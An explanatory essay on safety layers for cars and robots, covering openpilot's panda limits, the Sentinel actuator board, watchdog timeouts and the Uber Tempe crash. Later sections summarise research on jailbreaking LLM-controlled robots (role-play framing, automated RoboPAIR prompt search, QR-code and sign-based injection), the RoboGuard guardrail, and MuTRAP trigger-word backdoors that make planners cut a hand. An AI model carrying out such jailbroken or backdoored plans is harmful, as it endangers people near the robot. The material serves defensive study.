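The panda limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². openpilot's own code for Toyotas requests at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, because the cars drive better that way. If a faulty update changed this setting to 15, the panda would still block every request above 2.

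The braking limit protects against a planner that brakes hard for no reason, but it also rules out an emergency stop. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs 89 m to stop, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 m. The driver or the car's own emergency braking has to provide the harder braking. If the planner fails to detect a parked truck and holds a steady speed, it breaks none of the panda's limits.

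### When openpilot goes silent

The panda sends nothing when it powers up. According to the documentation for *opendbc*, the library that contains the safety code, a program must select a safety mode before the panda will transmit.

The panda also returns to this silent mode if openpilot crashes. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an unofficial study, describes a heartbeat that openpilot sends to the panda at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops because of a crash or a loose cable, the panda stops transmitting. A second, hardware watchdog restarts the microcontroller if the panda's own program hangs. The study does not specify how long the panda waits for a heartbeat, and it is a weaker source than comma.ai's own code, but the panda's status report includes a field for a lost heartbeat, which supports the account.

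Developers can easily leave the heartbeat check out of a test by accident, because comma.ai's Python library for the panda turns it off by default when a program connects. That is convenient on a workbench, but a test with the default settings won't show what happens when the heartbeat stops.

comma.ai's blog post justifies silence with the principle that in a car whose driver is always responsible, "doing nothing is always a safe option". On a bend, that holds only if the driver reacts. Suppose a car takes a curve with a radius of 400 m at 25 m/s, and loses its steering assistance. If it then travels straight on, it is 0.78 m off its path after one second and 3.1 m after two. comma.ai's own design requirements cover this case. After a sudden loss of steering in a turn, the driver should have at least one second before the car strays significantly.

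### Testing the safety code, and changing it

comma.ai checks the safety code automatically whenever a developer changes it. One program looks for violations of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing car software in the C language. Unit tests, which run small parts of the code with chosen inputs, cover each supported car variant and must execute every line. The developers also test the tests by planting deliberate faults to see whether the rule checker finds them. Further tests run on real panda boards and measure, for example, how long a message takes to pass through.

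These are strong practices for an open-source project, but executing every line does not show that the limits are right. If a developer misreads a car's torque scale and puts the same wrong number in the code and its test, the test will pass.

comma.ai says that it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and offers no warranty that openpilot is fit for any purpose. Observing guidelines is a weaker claim than certification. The panda does not have ASIL-D, the highest rating in that standard, which electric power steering requires.

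Anyone may copy and modify openpilot, and many users drive with modified versions, known as forks. Under the current policy, fork developers must not disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. If they change the safety code, they must not use the openpilot name, and they must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for their changes, and pass all of them. comma.ai bans developers and users who break these rules from its servers.

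The ban gives people a reason to comply, but it does not stop altered code from driving a car. Some fork developers modify the panda's code anyway and warn their users to expect a ban. The one technical barrier is that the official firmware leaves out the mode that transmits every message without checks, so a user who wants it has to compile and install their own version.

### Sentinel's caps and its rewritten commands

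A robot arm usually has no driver ready to brake, so its safety layer has to select the fallback itself. Keith Gariepy, a control-systems engineer, describes one design in *Sentinel*, a fundraising appeal on Manifund. A microcontroller board is wired between the robot's actuators and any controller, such as an AI agent or ROS 2 software.

Sentinel is a small project with no safety certification. Gariepy paid for all of it before the funding appeal, which sought $15,000 for a first stage and $50,000 in total. In the demonstration, an actuator moves freely between 10° and 170°. When the controller requests an angle outside that range, the board replaces it with the nearest limit and records both values.

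The Sentinel Safety Contract limits speed in actuator ticks per second and acceleration in ticks per second squared, where a tick is the smallest step that the actuator's position sensor counts. For example, suppose an actuator has 4,096 ticks per turn, a speed cap of 1,000 ticks per second and an acceleration cap of 4,000 ticks per second squared. If the controller requests full speed from rest, the board has to spread the change over a quarter of a second. The actuator can turn at no more than 88° per second, which moves the tip of a half-metre arm at about 0.77 m/s.

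If the acceleration cap also applies to braking, the same actuator needs a quarter of a second and 11° of travel to stop. It would then have to start braking at 159° to stay within a position limit of 170°. Designers have to check such limits together, because each can look reasonable on its own.

By default, Sentinel rewrites an excessive command instead of dropping it. The robot keeps working at the capped speed, so its operators have less reason to remove the board. But rewriting can also turn a meaningless command into one the robot carries out. If a software fault produces a request for 900°, the board changes it to 170° and the arm swings to the end of its range. Dropping the command would have left the arm where it was.

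A layer can avoid some of these cases by checking that a command is valid before limiting it. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide for robots that run learned controllers, puts a format check first, which rejects values such as NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). In most programming languages, NaN is neither greater nor less than any number, so a check that blocks only speeds greater than 1.5 lets it through. After the format check, the layer clamps each joint target to its range, then limits how far the target may change in one step and how fast. The guide recommends injecting a NaN to confirm that the layer rejects it.

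Sentinel also faces a risk because it reads every message on the wire. A garbled message could lock up the program that interprets it, which Gariepy calls a wedge. The controller could then no longer send a stop command, and a motor turning at a set speed might keep turning. Gariepy plans to test for this with malformed packets and fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or damaged inputs, and is aiming for zero wedges. The first $15,000 would pay for these tests, among other things, so the appeal reports no results.

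### Records that somebody else can check

Gariepy regards the board as the less original part of the project. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a forum post that accompanies the appeal, states that if a manufacturer says its safety layer works, another laboratory should be able to rerun the test. This is a narrower aim than making robots safe.

Each test is meant to produce an "evidence pack" with the settings, the firmware version, the number of trials, the commands that the board changed, the wedges and the delays. Each log entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so the fingerprints no longer match if somebody later edits or deletes an entry in the middle. A person who controls the board could still change entries and recompute the fingerprints without being detected, unless someone else had kept a copy of the latest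 fingerprint.

The packs report delays as percentiles, such as the time within which the board handles 99% of commands. This is more informative than a single best figure, but stopping distance depends on the worst case. At 200 commands per second, two commands every second take longer than the 99% figure.

The log also has a gap that matters more for safety: it records the value the controller requested and the value the board sent to the actuator, but not what the actuator did. A gear can slip, and motors can move without any command, as the Advanced Photon Source found in 2006. Sentinel's design includes a separate position sensor to check the real movement, but Gariepy has deferred it to a later stage, along with the tests of whether somebody can tamper with the board or wire around it. Until those tests are done, Sentinel offers evidence about faulty controllers but very little about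 people who want to defeat it.

In *Proposal*, the thread that asked robot developers to criticise the design, the practitioner who warned about second command paths also demanded a test suite that kills the supervisor, here the safety layer, to establish whether each component fails open or fails closed. Tests that still pass after the layer has been killed do not measure it.

The practitioner also wants tests under load, because a limit that holds at 10 commands per second may not hold at 200. Suppose the layer needs 8 milliseconds to check each command. It can easily keep up with 10 per second, but at 200 per second a command arrives every 5 milliseconds, and after one second 75 are waiting. The newest command will then reach the motor 0.6 seconds late. Every command is still within the limits, but the robot is acting on old information. A layer should therefore discard commands beyond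 a certain age, and a test should check that it does.

### How far a robot travels after a crash

A planner that crashes may leave its last command in force. Suppose a mobile robot is driving at 1.5 m/s when its planner stops responding. Its watchdog waits 0.5 seconds for a new command, the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows at 3 m/s². By the stopping-distance formula from the first section, with a total delay of 0.6 seconds, the robot travels

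d = 1.5 × 0.6 + 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.9 + 0.375 = 1.275 m

Without the wait for the watchdog, the robot would need 0.525 m to stop. The timeout accounts for more than half of the stopping distance, so shortening it would help more than better brakes. With a timeout of 0.1 seconds, the robot stops within 0.675 m.

A designer can also work backward from the available space. If people may stand 0.8 m in front of the robot, the timeout at 1.5 m/s can be at most 0.18 seconds. If the timeout must stay at 0.5 seconds, the speed limit must drop to about 1.03 m/s. A layer that monitors the free distance ahead can brake earlier than the watchdog, but only if it has its own working sensor and does not get the distance from the crashed computer.

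A watchdog that only checks whether messages are arriving can also miss a failure. Many programs run several tasks at once, and the task that sends heartbeats may keep running after the planning task has frozen. A communication program may also keep repeating the last command it received. The planner should number each new command or mark it with the time of the sensor data it is based on, so that the layer can detect repeats. This will still not catch a planner that keeps producing new but useless commands.

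### Braking, holding or cutting power

Once the watchdog expires, the layer needs a fallback that suits the machine. The common assumption that cutting the power is always safe is one of the project's likely sources of failure, according to Gariepy.

A wheeled robot can have this problem even on a level floor. If its wheels turn freely when the power fails, and friction slows it at only 0.2 m/s², it rolls 5.6 m from a speed of 1.5 m/s, compared with 0.375 m using its brakes. On a slope it might not stop at all. Spring-applied brakes, which close when the power fails, solve this for wheels and for many arm joints, but they add weight and cost, and cheaper robots may not have them.

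Gravity adds a risk for arms, because one that loses power while holding a 2 kg load may drop it. An object that falls 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s after less than half a second. Sentinel therefore defaults to an effort-limited hold, in which the motor keeps the joint in place with limited force until somebody resets it. The force limit is meant to reduce the resistance against a hand caught under the arm.

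The hold can also fail if it needs more torque than the limit allows. A 2 kg load at the end of a half-metre arm needs 9.8 newton-metres at the joint, before counting the arm's own weight. If the limit is 8 newton-metres, the arm sinks. Sentinel's contract calls for monitoring for such slips and a stronger response that depends on the type of robot, but that response is also deferred.

*Hardware Safety Layers* describes two fallbacks. If commands stop, the controller holds the last safe target or enters another safe state that its designer chose. If a person presses the stop button, the motors lose torque immediately. The guide comes from a project that works with the Unitree G1 humanoid, which would collapse if it lost torque while standing. Cutting torque may still be right if the robot's hand is crushing someone's fingers, but wrong if a child is standing next to it.

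"Hold the last target" also has different effects in different robots. If the target is a joint angle, the joint stops there, but if it is a speed, the motor keeps turning.

### A wrong setting in the planner, and a wrong limit

A motion-safety layer contains a planner's configuration errors when they produce excessive commands. If a technician sets the planner to millimetres per second while the robot expects metres per second, a request for 1.5 m/s arrives as 1,500 m/s, and the layer reduces or blocks it. The layer does not stop a planner with the wrong map from sending the robot to the wrong room at a permitted speed.

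If the layer contains a wrong number, there may be nothing further down the chain to catch it. Suppose a workshop replaces the actuator in the Sentinel example with a model that has 1,024 ticks per turn, and leaves the cap at 1,000 ticks per second. The cap now allows 352° per second, and the tip of the arm can move at 3.1 m/s, four times as fast as intended. The board enforces the cap exactly and logs no violation. Rerunning the software tests would not reveal the error either, so somebody has to measure the arm's actual speed.

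openpilot has a similar dependency. It identifies the car automatically from the versions of the software in the car's computers, and the panda needs a safety mode that matches the car. With the wrong mode, the panda would enforce limits meant for a different vehicle. Often it would probably block everything, since manufacturers use different messages, but between two similar models the error could be harder to notice.

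A limit can also become ineffective because of the equipment that receives the commands. Many cars have a parking mode in which the steering motor applies much more force, because the wheels are hard to turn at low speed. comma.ai once tested a Prius on a closed airstrip to see what would happen if a false low speed reading made the steering unit use this mode at high speed. The engineer in charge thought the car would flip over. An outside layer could limit how fast the steering angle changes, but it would have to rely on an angle sensor not designed for that purpose. openpilot therefore uses only the messages that manufacturers provide for driver assistance, so that the steering unit's own limits stay in force.

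A working layer is enough of a precaution against errors in the planner, but errors in the limits require more. A second person should check each value and its units, and the installer should repeat a physical test after every hardware change. The layer should not start if a limit is missing, since some programs treat an empty field as "no limit".

### The Uber crash in Tempe

People may also switch off a safety layer on purpose, for a technical reason. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

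According to the report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking from the factory. Uber's installation turned both off when its software was driving and left them on when a person drove. According to the report, this was because Uber's radar could interfere with Volvo's, and because the car's brake unit had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

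The emergency braking was the kind of layer that could have contained the planner's error, because it had its own sensors and did not depend on Uber's classification. The problem with the brake unit was real, but engineers could have solved it with a priority rule, such as having the car follow whichever system requested more braking. Uber could also have made its software refuse to drive unless an independent braking system was active. Instead, it relied on the operator, who was looking at a phone. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

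Uber's software added a further delay by holding back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to react. Uber had built in the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for something that was not there. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active while its own software drove.

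### Why people switch safety layers off

False alarms and needless stops give even well-meaning operators a motive to weaken a safety layer. In *Heartbeat*, a post on a forum for machine builders, Rudziankou describes a hydraulic machine whose display unit sends a signal that changes about every 100 milliseconds. The main controller disables its outputs if the signal doesn't change for more than 500 milliseconds. The signal kept freezing for 100 to 3,000 milliseconds, sometimes longer, and each freeze over the 500-millisecond limit shut the machine down.

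Lengthening the timeout to tolerate a 3-second gap would also delay the stop after a real crash. With a 3-second timeout, the mobile robot in the earlier example would travel about 5 m before it stopped. The watchdog might still pass an inspection, but it would not protect anyone within that distance.

It is better to find out why the signal disappears. If each change had an independent 1% chance of getting lost, five losses in a row would happen about once in 30 years of continuous running. Frequent half-second gaps therefore point to a shared cause, such as an overloaded network or a program that pauses. The display unit in Rudziankou's machine had no safety function, so the machine may not need to stop when only the display freezes.

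openpilot's users showed what happens when a safety rule annoys people. openpilot used to disengage whenever the driver pressed the accelerator, and many forks simply removed the two lines of code responsible. comma.ai then changed the official version so that drivers could press the accelerator without disengaging, and had the panda block openpilot's acceleration and braking for as long as the pedal was down. Drivers got the convenience they wanted, and the safety code kept control of the hazard.

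Gariepy has the same concern about Sentinel and asks in the forum post whether needless stops would tempt people to bypass it. The project addresses this by rewriting commands, which reduces the number of stops, but operators may then no longer notice that the planner regularly sends commands that exceed the limit. The board logs every correction, so a technician who reads the log can repair the planner before anyone is tempted to raise the limit.

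## RoboGuard: planners given adversarial prompts

A planner that works correctly can still produce a harmful plan if someone asks for one. Companies train language models to refuse such requests, and a prompt that gets past the refusal is a jailbreak. In 2024, two groups tested whether this training, which mostly concerns text, also stops a robot from carrying out harmful requests.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, attacked robot systems by talking to them, as any user could, without knowing which model was inside. They wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions and tried three kinds of attack. The first wrapped the request in a role or a story. The second exploited planners that return both a spoken reply and a list of actions, since a model sometimes refused in the reply but listed the harmful action anyway. The third described the physical steps without naming their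 purpose.

With GPT-4-turbo, plain requests produced the harmful action 25% of the time, and the three attacks produced it 83%, 66% and 65% of the time. Ready-made jailbreaks for chatbots succeeded less often than plain requests, because the model tended to stop acting as a robot and return only text. On real robot arms, with 35 trials per attack, the attacks succeeded about 69% of the time and plain requests 23%.

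Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated the search for such prompts with a program called RoboPAIR. One language model writes a prompt and the robot's planner answers it. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third checks whether the robot could execute it, because attacks designed for chatbots often produced calls to functions the robot did not have. The first model then uses both results to improve the prompt.

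Robey and colleagues attacked an Nvidia self-driving model whose internals they could fully access, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal whose software they partly knew, and a commercial Unitree Go2 that they could only talk to. The attack success rate was often 100%.

These weaknesses persist in models released after 2024. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, ran both groups' attacks and one other on a simulated household robot. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks produced the harmful outcome. The trends were largely the same with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer open model.

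An attacker may not need to address the robot. In the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, Antipov (2026) describes a demonstration by a team called BT6 at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. BT6 used a Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models, and influenced it only through the robot's camera and microphone. Speech near the robot could make its behaviour more aggressive, and a QR code in view could make it run up to a person and jump. The demonstration is evidence that the attack can work on recent models, but Antipov gives no success rates.

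BT6 also found a command in the Go2's firmware that turns off obstacle avoidance. If a planner can send such a command, a hostile prompt can remove a protection and then cause a dangerous movement. ROSClaw's validator blocked this attack on the TurtleBot3 by refusing all service calls and parameter changes. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) explains that hostile instructions can also come from text printed on a sign or poster.

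### RoboGuard's two stages

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward near a cliff. A filter that looks for harmful words would miss the danger. To catch such dangers, RoboGuard, a plan-level guardrail described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), derives its rules from a map of the scene and updates them as the map changes.

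The robot's designer writes a few general rules. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and the current map. The map lists the regions where the robot can drive, how those regions connect, and the objects and people in them. The second model never receives the user's instructions, so a jailbreak typed to the planner does not reach it.

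This protected model works through each rule step by step and writes constraints for the current scene in linear temporal logic, which extends the usual "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "at some point". In the second stage, a program with no language model in it checks the planner's proposed actions against the constraints.

Suppose a warehouse has four regions in a row, called dock, aisle_1, aisle_2 and store, and the map shows a person in aisle_2. From the rule against harming anyone, the protected model writes

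G(!goto(aisle_2))

The exclamation mark means "not", so the constraint forbids the robot from going to aisle_2 at any step. Suppose a jailbroken planner proposes driving to aisle_1 and then to aisle_2. The checking program turns the constraint into a state machine with two states, "safe" and "violated". The machine starts in "safe" and stays there after the first action. The second action moves it to "violated", which it cannot leave, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. If the plan had ended at aisle_1, RoboGuard would have passed it unchanged.

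When the algorithm rejects a plan, it returns the constraints instead. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the planner then made a new plan, which might, for example, be to look at a shelf from aisle_1.

Some harms depend on the order of actions. For an emergency exit, a suitable constraint is

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

The constraint requires that whenever the robot goes to the exit, a later action takes it elsewhere. A plan can therefore pass through the exit but not end there. The logic specifies the order of events but not their timing, so a robot that waits at the exit for ten minutes before leaving also satisfies the constraint.

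Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage enforces the constraints whatever the planner proposes, much as a motion-safety layer's guarantee holds for every possible input. But the proof covers only the constraints that a language model wrote, and these can be incomplete even in the small warehouse. The planner in their experiments could also move the robot by inspecting an object or mapping a region, since both actions take the robot to the region concerned. The protected model has to forbid these actions for aisle_2 too.

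The goto action picks the shortest path itself, so an order to drive from the dock to the store would take the robot through aisle_2 even though the plan never names that aisle. Lower-level collision avoidance has to protect the person there.

### How many unsafe plans got through

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a Jackal robot and a GPT-4o planner called SPINE. They chose seven harmful behaviours, phrased each in ten ways, and tried every phrasing in three kinds of simulated environments based on the robot's real maps, for 210 trials per attack. In the adaptive attacks, RoboPAIR directly attacked the guarded robot and could use information it gained about RoboGuard.

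| Attack | What the attacker sees of RoboGuard | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed fictional framing | Nothing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | Nothing | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Its decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Its decisions and map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR | Its decisions and constraints | – | 3.8% |
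| Adaptive RoboPAIR | All of these | – | 5.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that RoboGuard cuts the attack success rate from over 92% to below 3%, but the two attackers who could read the constraints succeeded more often than that. On the physical Jackal, prepared RoboPAIR prompts succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

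Since the second stage enforces whatever constraints it receives, the failures came from constraints that the protected model left out or got wrong. In some trials, it had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building trials, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making its output more random raised it further to 25.7%.

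RoboGuard did not stop any of the ordinary tasks, such as finding a seat or checking whether a door was closed. Few of these require the robot to approach a person, so they are a weak test for false alarms. Handing someone a parcel would be a harder test. The designer also has to choose rules that suit the job. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders, and the robot could still carry out requests to find and assess injured people.

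### The same guardrail in a household

Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails, including RoboGuard, on 300 unsafe household instructions under five attacks, and on 300 safe instructions. RoboGuard did much worse than in its own evaluation. It only halved harmful outcomes, from 47.7% to 23.9%, and did not intervene in 82% of the attacks.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. For a robot that only drives and looks, a rule that keeps it away from people prevents many of the harms in the original tests. Household dangers include fire, electric shock and poisoning, which can result from combining ordinary objects. The protected model would have to identify each dangerous combination in advance and write a constraint against it.

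The benchmark's figures for RoboGuard are also hard to reconcile. If RoboGuard intervened in 18% of attacks, and all of those would otherwise have caused harm, the rate should have dropped from 47.7% to about 30% at best. Wang and colleagues credit the extra reduction to replanning, but by their definition replanning should count as an intervention. RoboGuard may have affected some runs in ways that weren't counted as interventions.

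| Guardrail | Harmful outcomes under attack | Effect on safe instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 65% of tasks completed |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3% blocked, 64% completed |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | Tasks took 2.8 times as long |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 20.1% | 3% blocked |
| RoboSafe, a model-written check on each action | 5.8% | 91% blocked, 11% completed |

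RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it refused nine out of ten legitimate requests, too many for the robot to be of much use. Llama Guard missed 44% of attacks when it checked plans as text and 66% when it was given the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of harmless household objects makes the model more likely to judge a plan safe.

The planner without a guardrail completed only 65% of safe tasks, so some attacks presumably failed because the robot couldn't complete the task. A more capable planner might carry out more of the harmful plans. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may write both better constraints and better attacks.

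### What must stay trusted

In RoboGuard's threat model, the attacker can write any prompt to the planner. In the strictest test, the attacker also sees the map, the constraints and the reasoning behind them, but cannot change any of these. The designer's rules, the protected model, the checking program and the software that carries out approved actions must stay intact, and the map must be accurate.

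The map is the most exposed of these, because the robot builds it from its sensors. An earlier version of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) warns that robot perception is often noisy and open to attack, and that a badly compromised map would lead to wrong constraints. In one trial on the real Jackal, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people yet, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. RoboGuard added a constraint, which stopped the attack, only after the mapping software detected a person. If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for a constraint. A person wrongly recorded on the map could also keep the robot out of a room where it has work to do.

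The map may also give an attacker a way to reach the one model that RoboGuard is supposed to shield. When the planner inspects an object, a vision-language model answers a question about it, and the answer can update the map, which the protected model reads as text. An answer that repeats hostile text from a poster could therefore pass that text to the protected model. Ravichandran and colleagues did not test this, since all their attacks used prompts to the planner. A designer could reduce the risk by restricting the map to labels from a fixed list.

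### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

A test with fixed prompts measures an average. Let f(x) be the probability that prompt x gets a harmful plan past the guardrail. A test on n prompts estimates

(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

An adaptive attacker changes the prompt in response to what the guardrail does, to find the prompt x with the largest f(x). The average puts no useful limit on that maximum. An average of 2.3% could mean that every prompt succeeds 2.3% of the time, or that about one prompt in 43 always succeeds and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds a prompt that works can keep using it.

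RoboGuard may be closer to the second case. Its protected model runs with its randomness setting at zero, so it will usually write the same constraints, with the same gaps, for the same map.

Repeated attempts help the attacker even in the first case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 2.3%, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.977ᵏ, which is about 50% after 30 attempts and 90% after 100. An operator can make this harder by locking out a user after several rejected plans, if the robot can tell its users apart.

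The adaptive tests of RoboGuard are better evidence than the fixed prompts, but they don't give an upper limit. RoboPAIR achieved the 5.2% with five rounds per trial, using GPT-4o to write its prompts. An attacker with more rounds, a stronger model or a different method might do better. Milad Nasr of Anthropic discussed stronger adaptive attacks that bypass such defences in a 2026 talk at Stanford, *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attacks targeted the planner and did not adapt to the guardrails, so RoboSafe's low rate of harm is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it.

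RoboGuard's design gives an attacker fewer options. A new story or cleverer wording does not change the constraints, because the protected model never reads the prompt. The attacker has to find a harmful plan that the constraints allow. A given map has finitely many plans up to a certain length, so a designer could use a program to find such plans in advance and tighten the constraints to exclude them. The program would still need a correct description of which plans are harmful.

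### Reading meaning and limiting motion

A motion-safety layer avoids this search problem because it does not depend on a prompt's wording and its guarantee covers every command. But it can prevent fewer than half of the seven behaviours in the RoboGuard tests.

| Harmful behaviour | Can a limit on motion prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Hitting a person | Yes, if the sensors detect the person in time |
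| Knocking a shelf onto someone | Yes, if the layer also keeps the robot away from shelves |
| Entering a dangerous area | Yes, if the stored limits include that area |
| Carrying a bomb to people | No |
| Blocking an emergency exit | No |
| Finding a weapon | No |
| Secretly watching someone | No |

In the emergency exit case, the layer's usual fallback of braking to a stop would complete the attack, because a robot standing still in the doorway blocks the exit. A plan-level guardrail can detect this because it has the information that the region is an exit.

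A plan-level guardrail can also misinterpret meaning, as with the hammer, and it is slow. In the benchmark, RoboGuard's own processing took 7.6 seconds per task on average. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 7.6 m in that time and may no longer be where the map shows them. A motion-safety layer can respond within a fraction of a second.

In a robot with both a guardrail and a motion-safety layer, the layer should therefore not depend on the guardrail's output. If the guardrail approves a plan to drive into aisle_2 because the map is out of date, the layer should still brake for the person there. Some attacks still get past both, such as a planted trigger that causes harm at a permitted speed, or injected text that sends the robot on a harmless-looking mission nobody authorised.

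A hostile prompt can compromise the robot's computer as well as its plan. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they gained full control of a Unitree robot's computer by prompt injection into its AI agent. With that control, an attacker could alter a motion-safety layer running on the same computer, but a layer on a separate microcontroller, like openpilot's panda, might still stop the robot.

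## PROTEA: a planted trigger and harm done at permitted speed

The attackers in the RoboGuard tests had to find words that would make a sound planner produce a harmful plan. An attacker who can influence the planner's training can instead plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, October 2026) reports on two papers from Binghamton University in New York. One plants a backdoor in a household robot's planner, and the other proposes a defence called PROTEA.

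### The backdoored planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for a common setup in which one large language model on a central server plans for many robots. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that is sent with every request and adapts the model to a job such as kitchen work. The attacker either supplies the data used to train the soft prompt or gains access to the training, and does not need to tamper with the robot or the central model. To trigger the attack later, the attacker only has to get a particular word into a request.

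The researchers tried this with seven openly available models. When a request contained a trigger word, the planners produced between 97% and 100% of the steps in the planted plan. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared. In a simulated home, the backdoored planners completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones (71% against 69% for Llama-2-7B, averaged over six tasks). An owner who tests the robot on everyday chores is therefore unlikely to notice the backdoor.

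Blocking a trigger word after an incident may not help much either, because one planner can have many triggers. With 20 triggers, the least reliable one still produced 98% of the harmful steps, while other words set off the behaviour in only 1.6% of cases. Different triggers can also lead to different harms. In one test, the planner responded to one trigger with a plan to cut a hand and to another with a plan to put a cat on a stove and switch on the stove.

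The physical demonstration used a UR5e robot arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled base, and an overhead camera. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. The researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and made the cutting movement on the toy hand. This shows that an ordinary arm can carry out such a plan, but not how badly a real blade would injure someone. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot.

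### How PROTEA checks a plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the planner may be compromised and uses a separate language model to judge the plans. It also assumes that this judge is trustworthy and receives a description of the objects around the robot, including their properties and positions relative to each other.

PROTEA first removes from the description any objects that the plan does not involve. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, giving the judge the action, the list of actions the robot can perform, the current description of the objects and the actions already approved. If the judge finds the action harmless, PROTEA makes another language model call to work out how the action would change the objects, and stores the result for the next step. If the judge finds the action malicious, the robot halts and the planner has to produce a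 new plan under extra constraints.

The stored description helps with harms that build up over several steps. Suppose a robot plans to pour bleach into a cup, tidy another room, carry the cup to the table and serve coffee in it. Serving coffee looks harmless by itself, but PROTEA's record still lists bleach in the cup. PROTEA doesn't need a rule about bleach written beforehand, whereas RoboGuard's temporal-logic checks start from rules that a designer supplies.

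Altaweel and colleagues compared PROTEA with two simpler checks. In the simplest, which they call the naive method, the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the home in a single pass. The other also uses a single pass but leaves irrelevant objects out of the description.

To build the test dataset, HarmPlan, the researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours they had written by hand into 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator. In easy cases the harmful actions were grouped together at the beginning or end of the plan, and in hard cases at least five harmless steps separated them. The table gives the results for three of the six judges.

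| Judge | Harmful plans caught, naive method | Alarms that were correct, naive method | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the naive method and raised many more false alarms. Judging one step at a time, the models flagged merely wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels. The other three judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, caught only 79%, 53% and 51% of harmful plans with the naive method. Removing irrelevant objects helped them considerably, and PROTEA helped them most. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the best method for a current model may differ.

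False alarms matter more in a home than in this dataset, because hardly any real plans are malicious. If a judge wrongly stops 5% of harmless plans, and one plan in 10,000 is malicious, the owner will see about 500 false alarms for each real attack. Many owners would switch the judge off long before they had seen that many.

HarmPlan covers fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. It has no category for cutting a person, so the detection rates are little evidence of how well a judge would catch the knife attack. A judge would probably reject a step that reads "cut hand", though. Losses of important items were the hardest to detect. The PROTEA paper demonstrates one on a robot arm, which throws away a box with medicine in it during a coffee-serving task.

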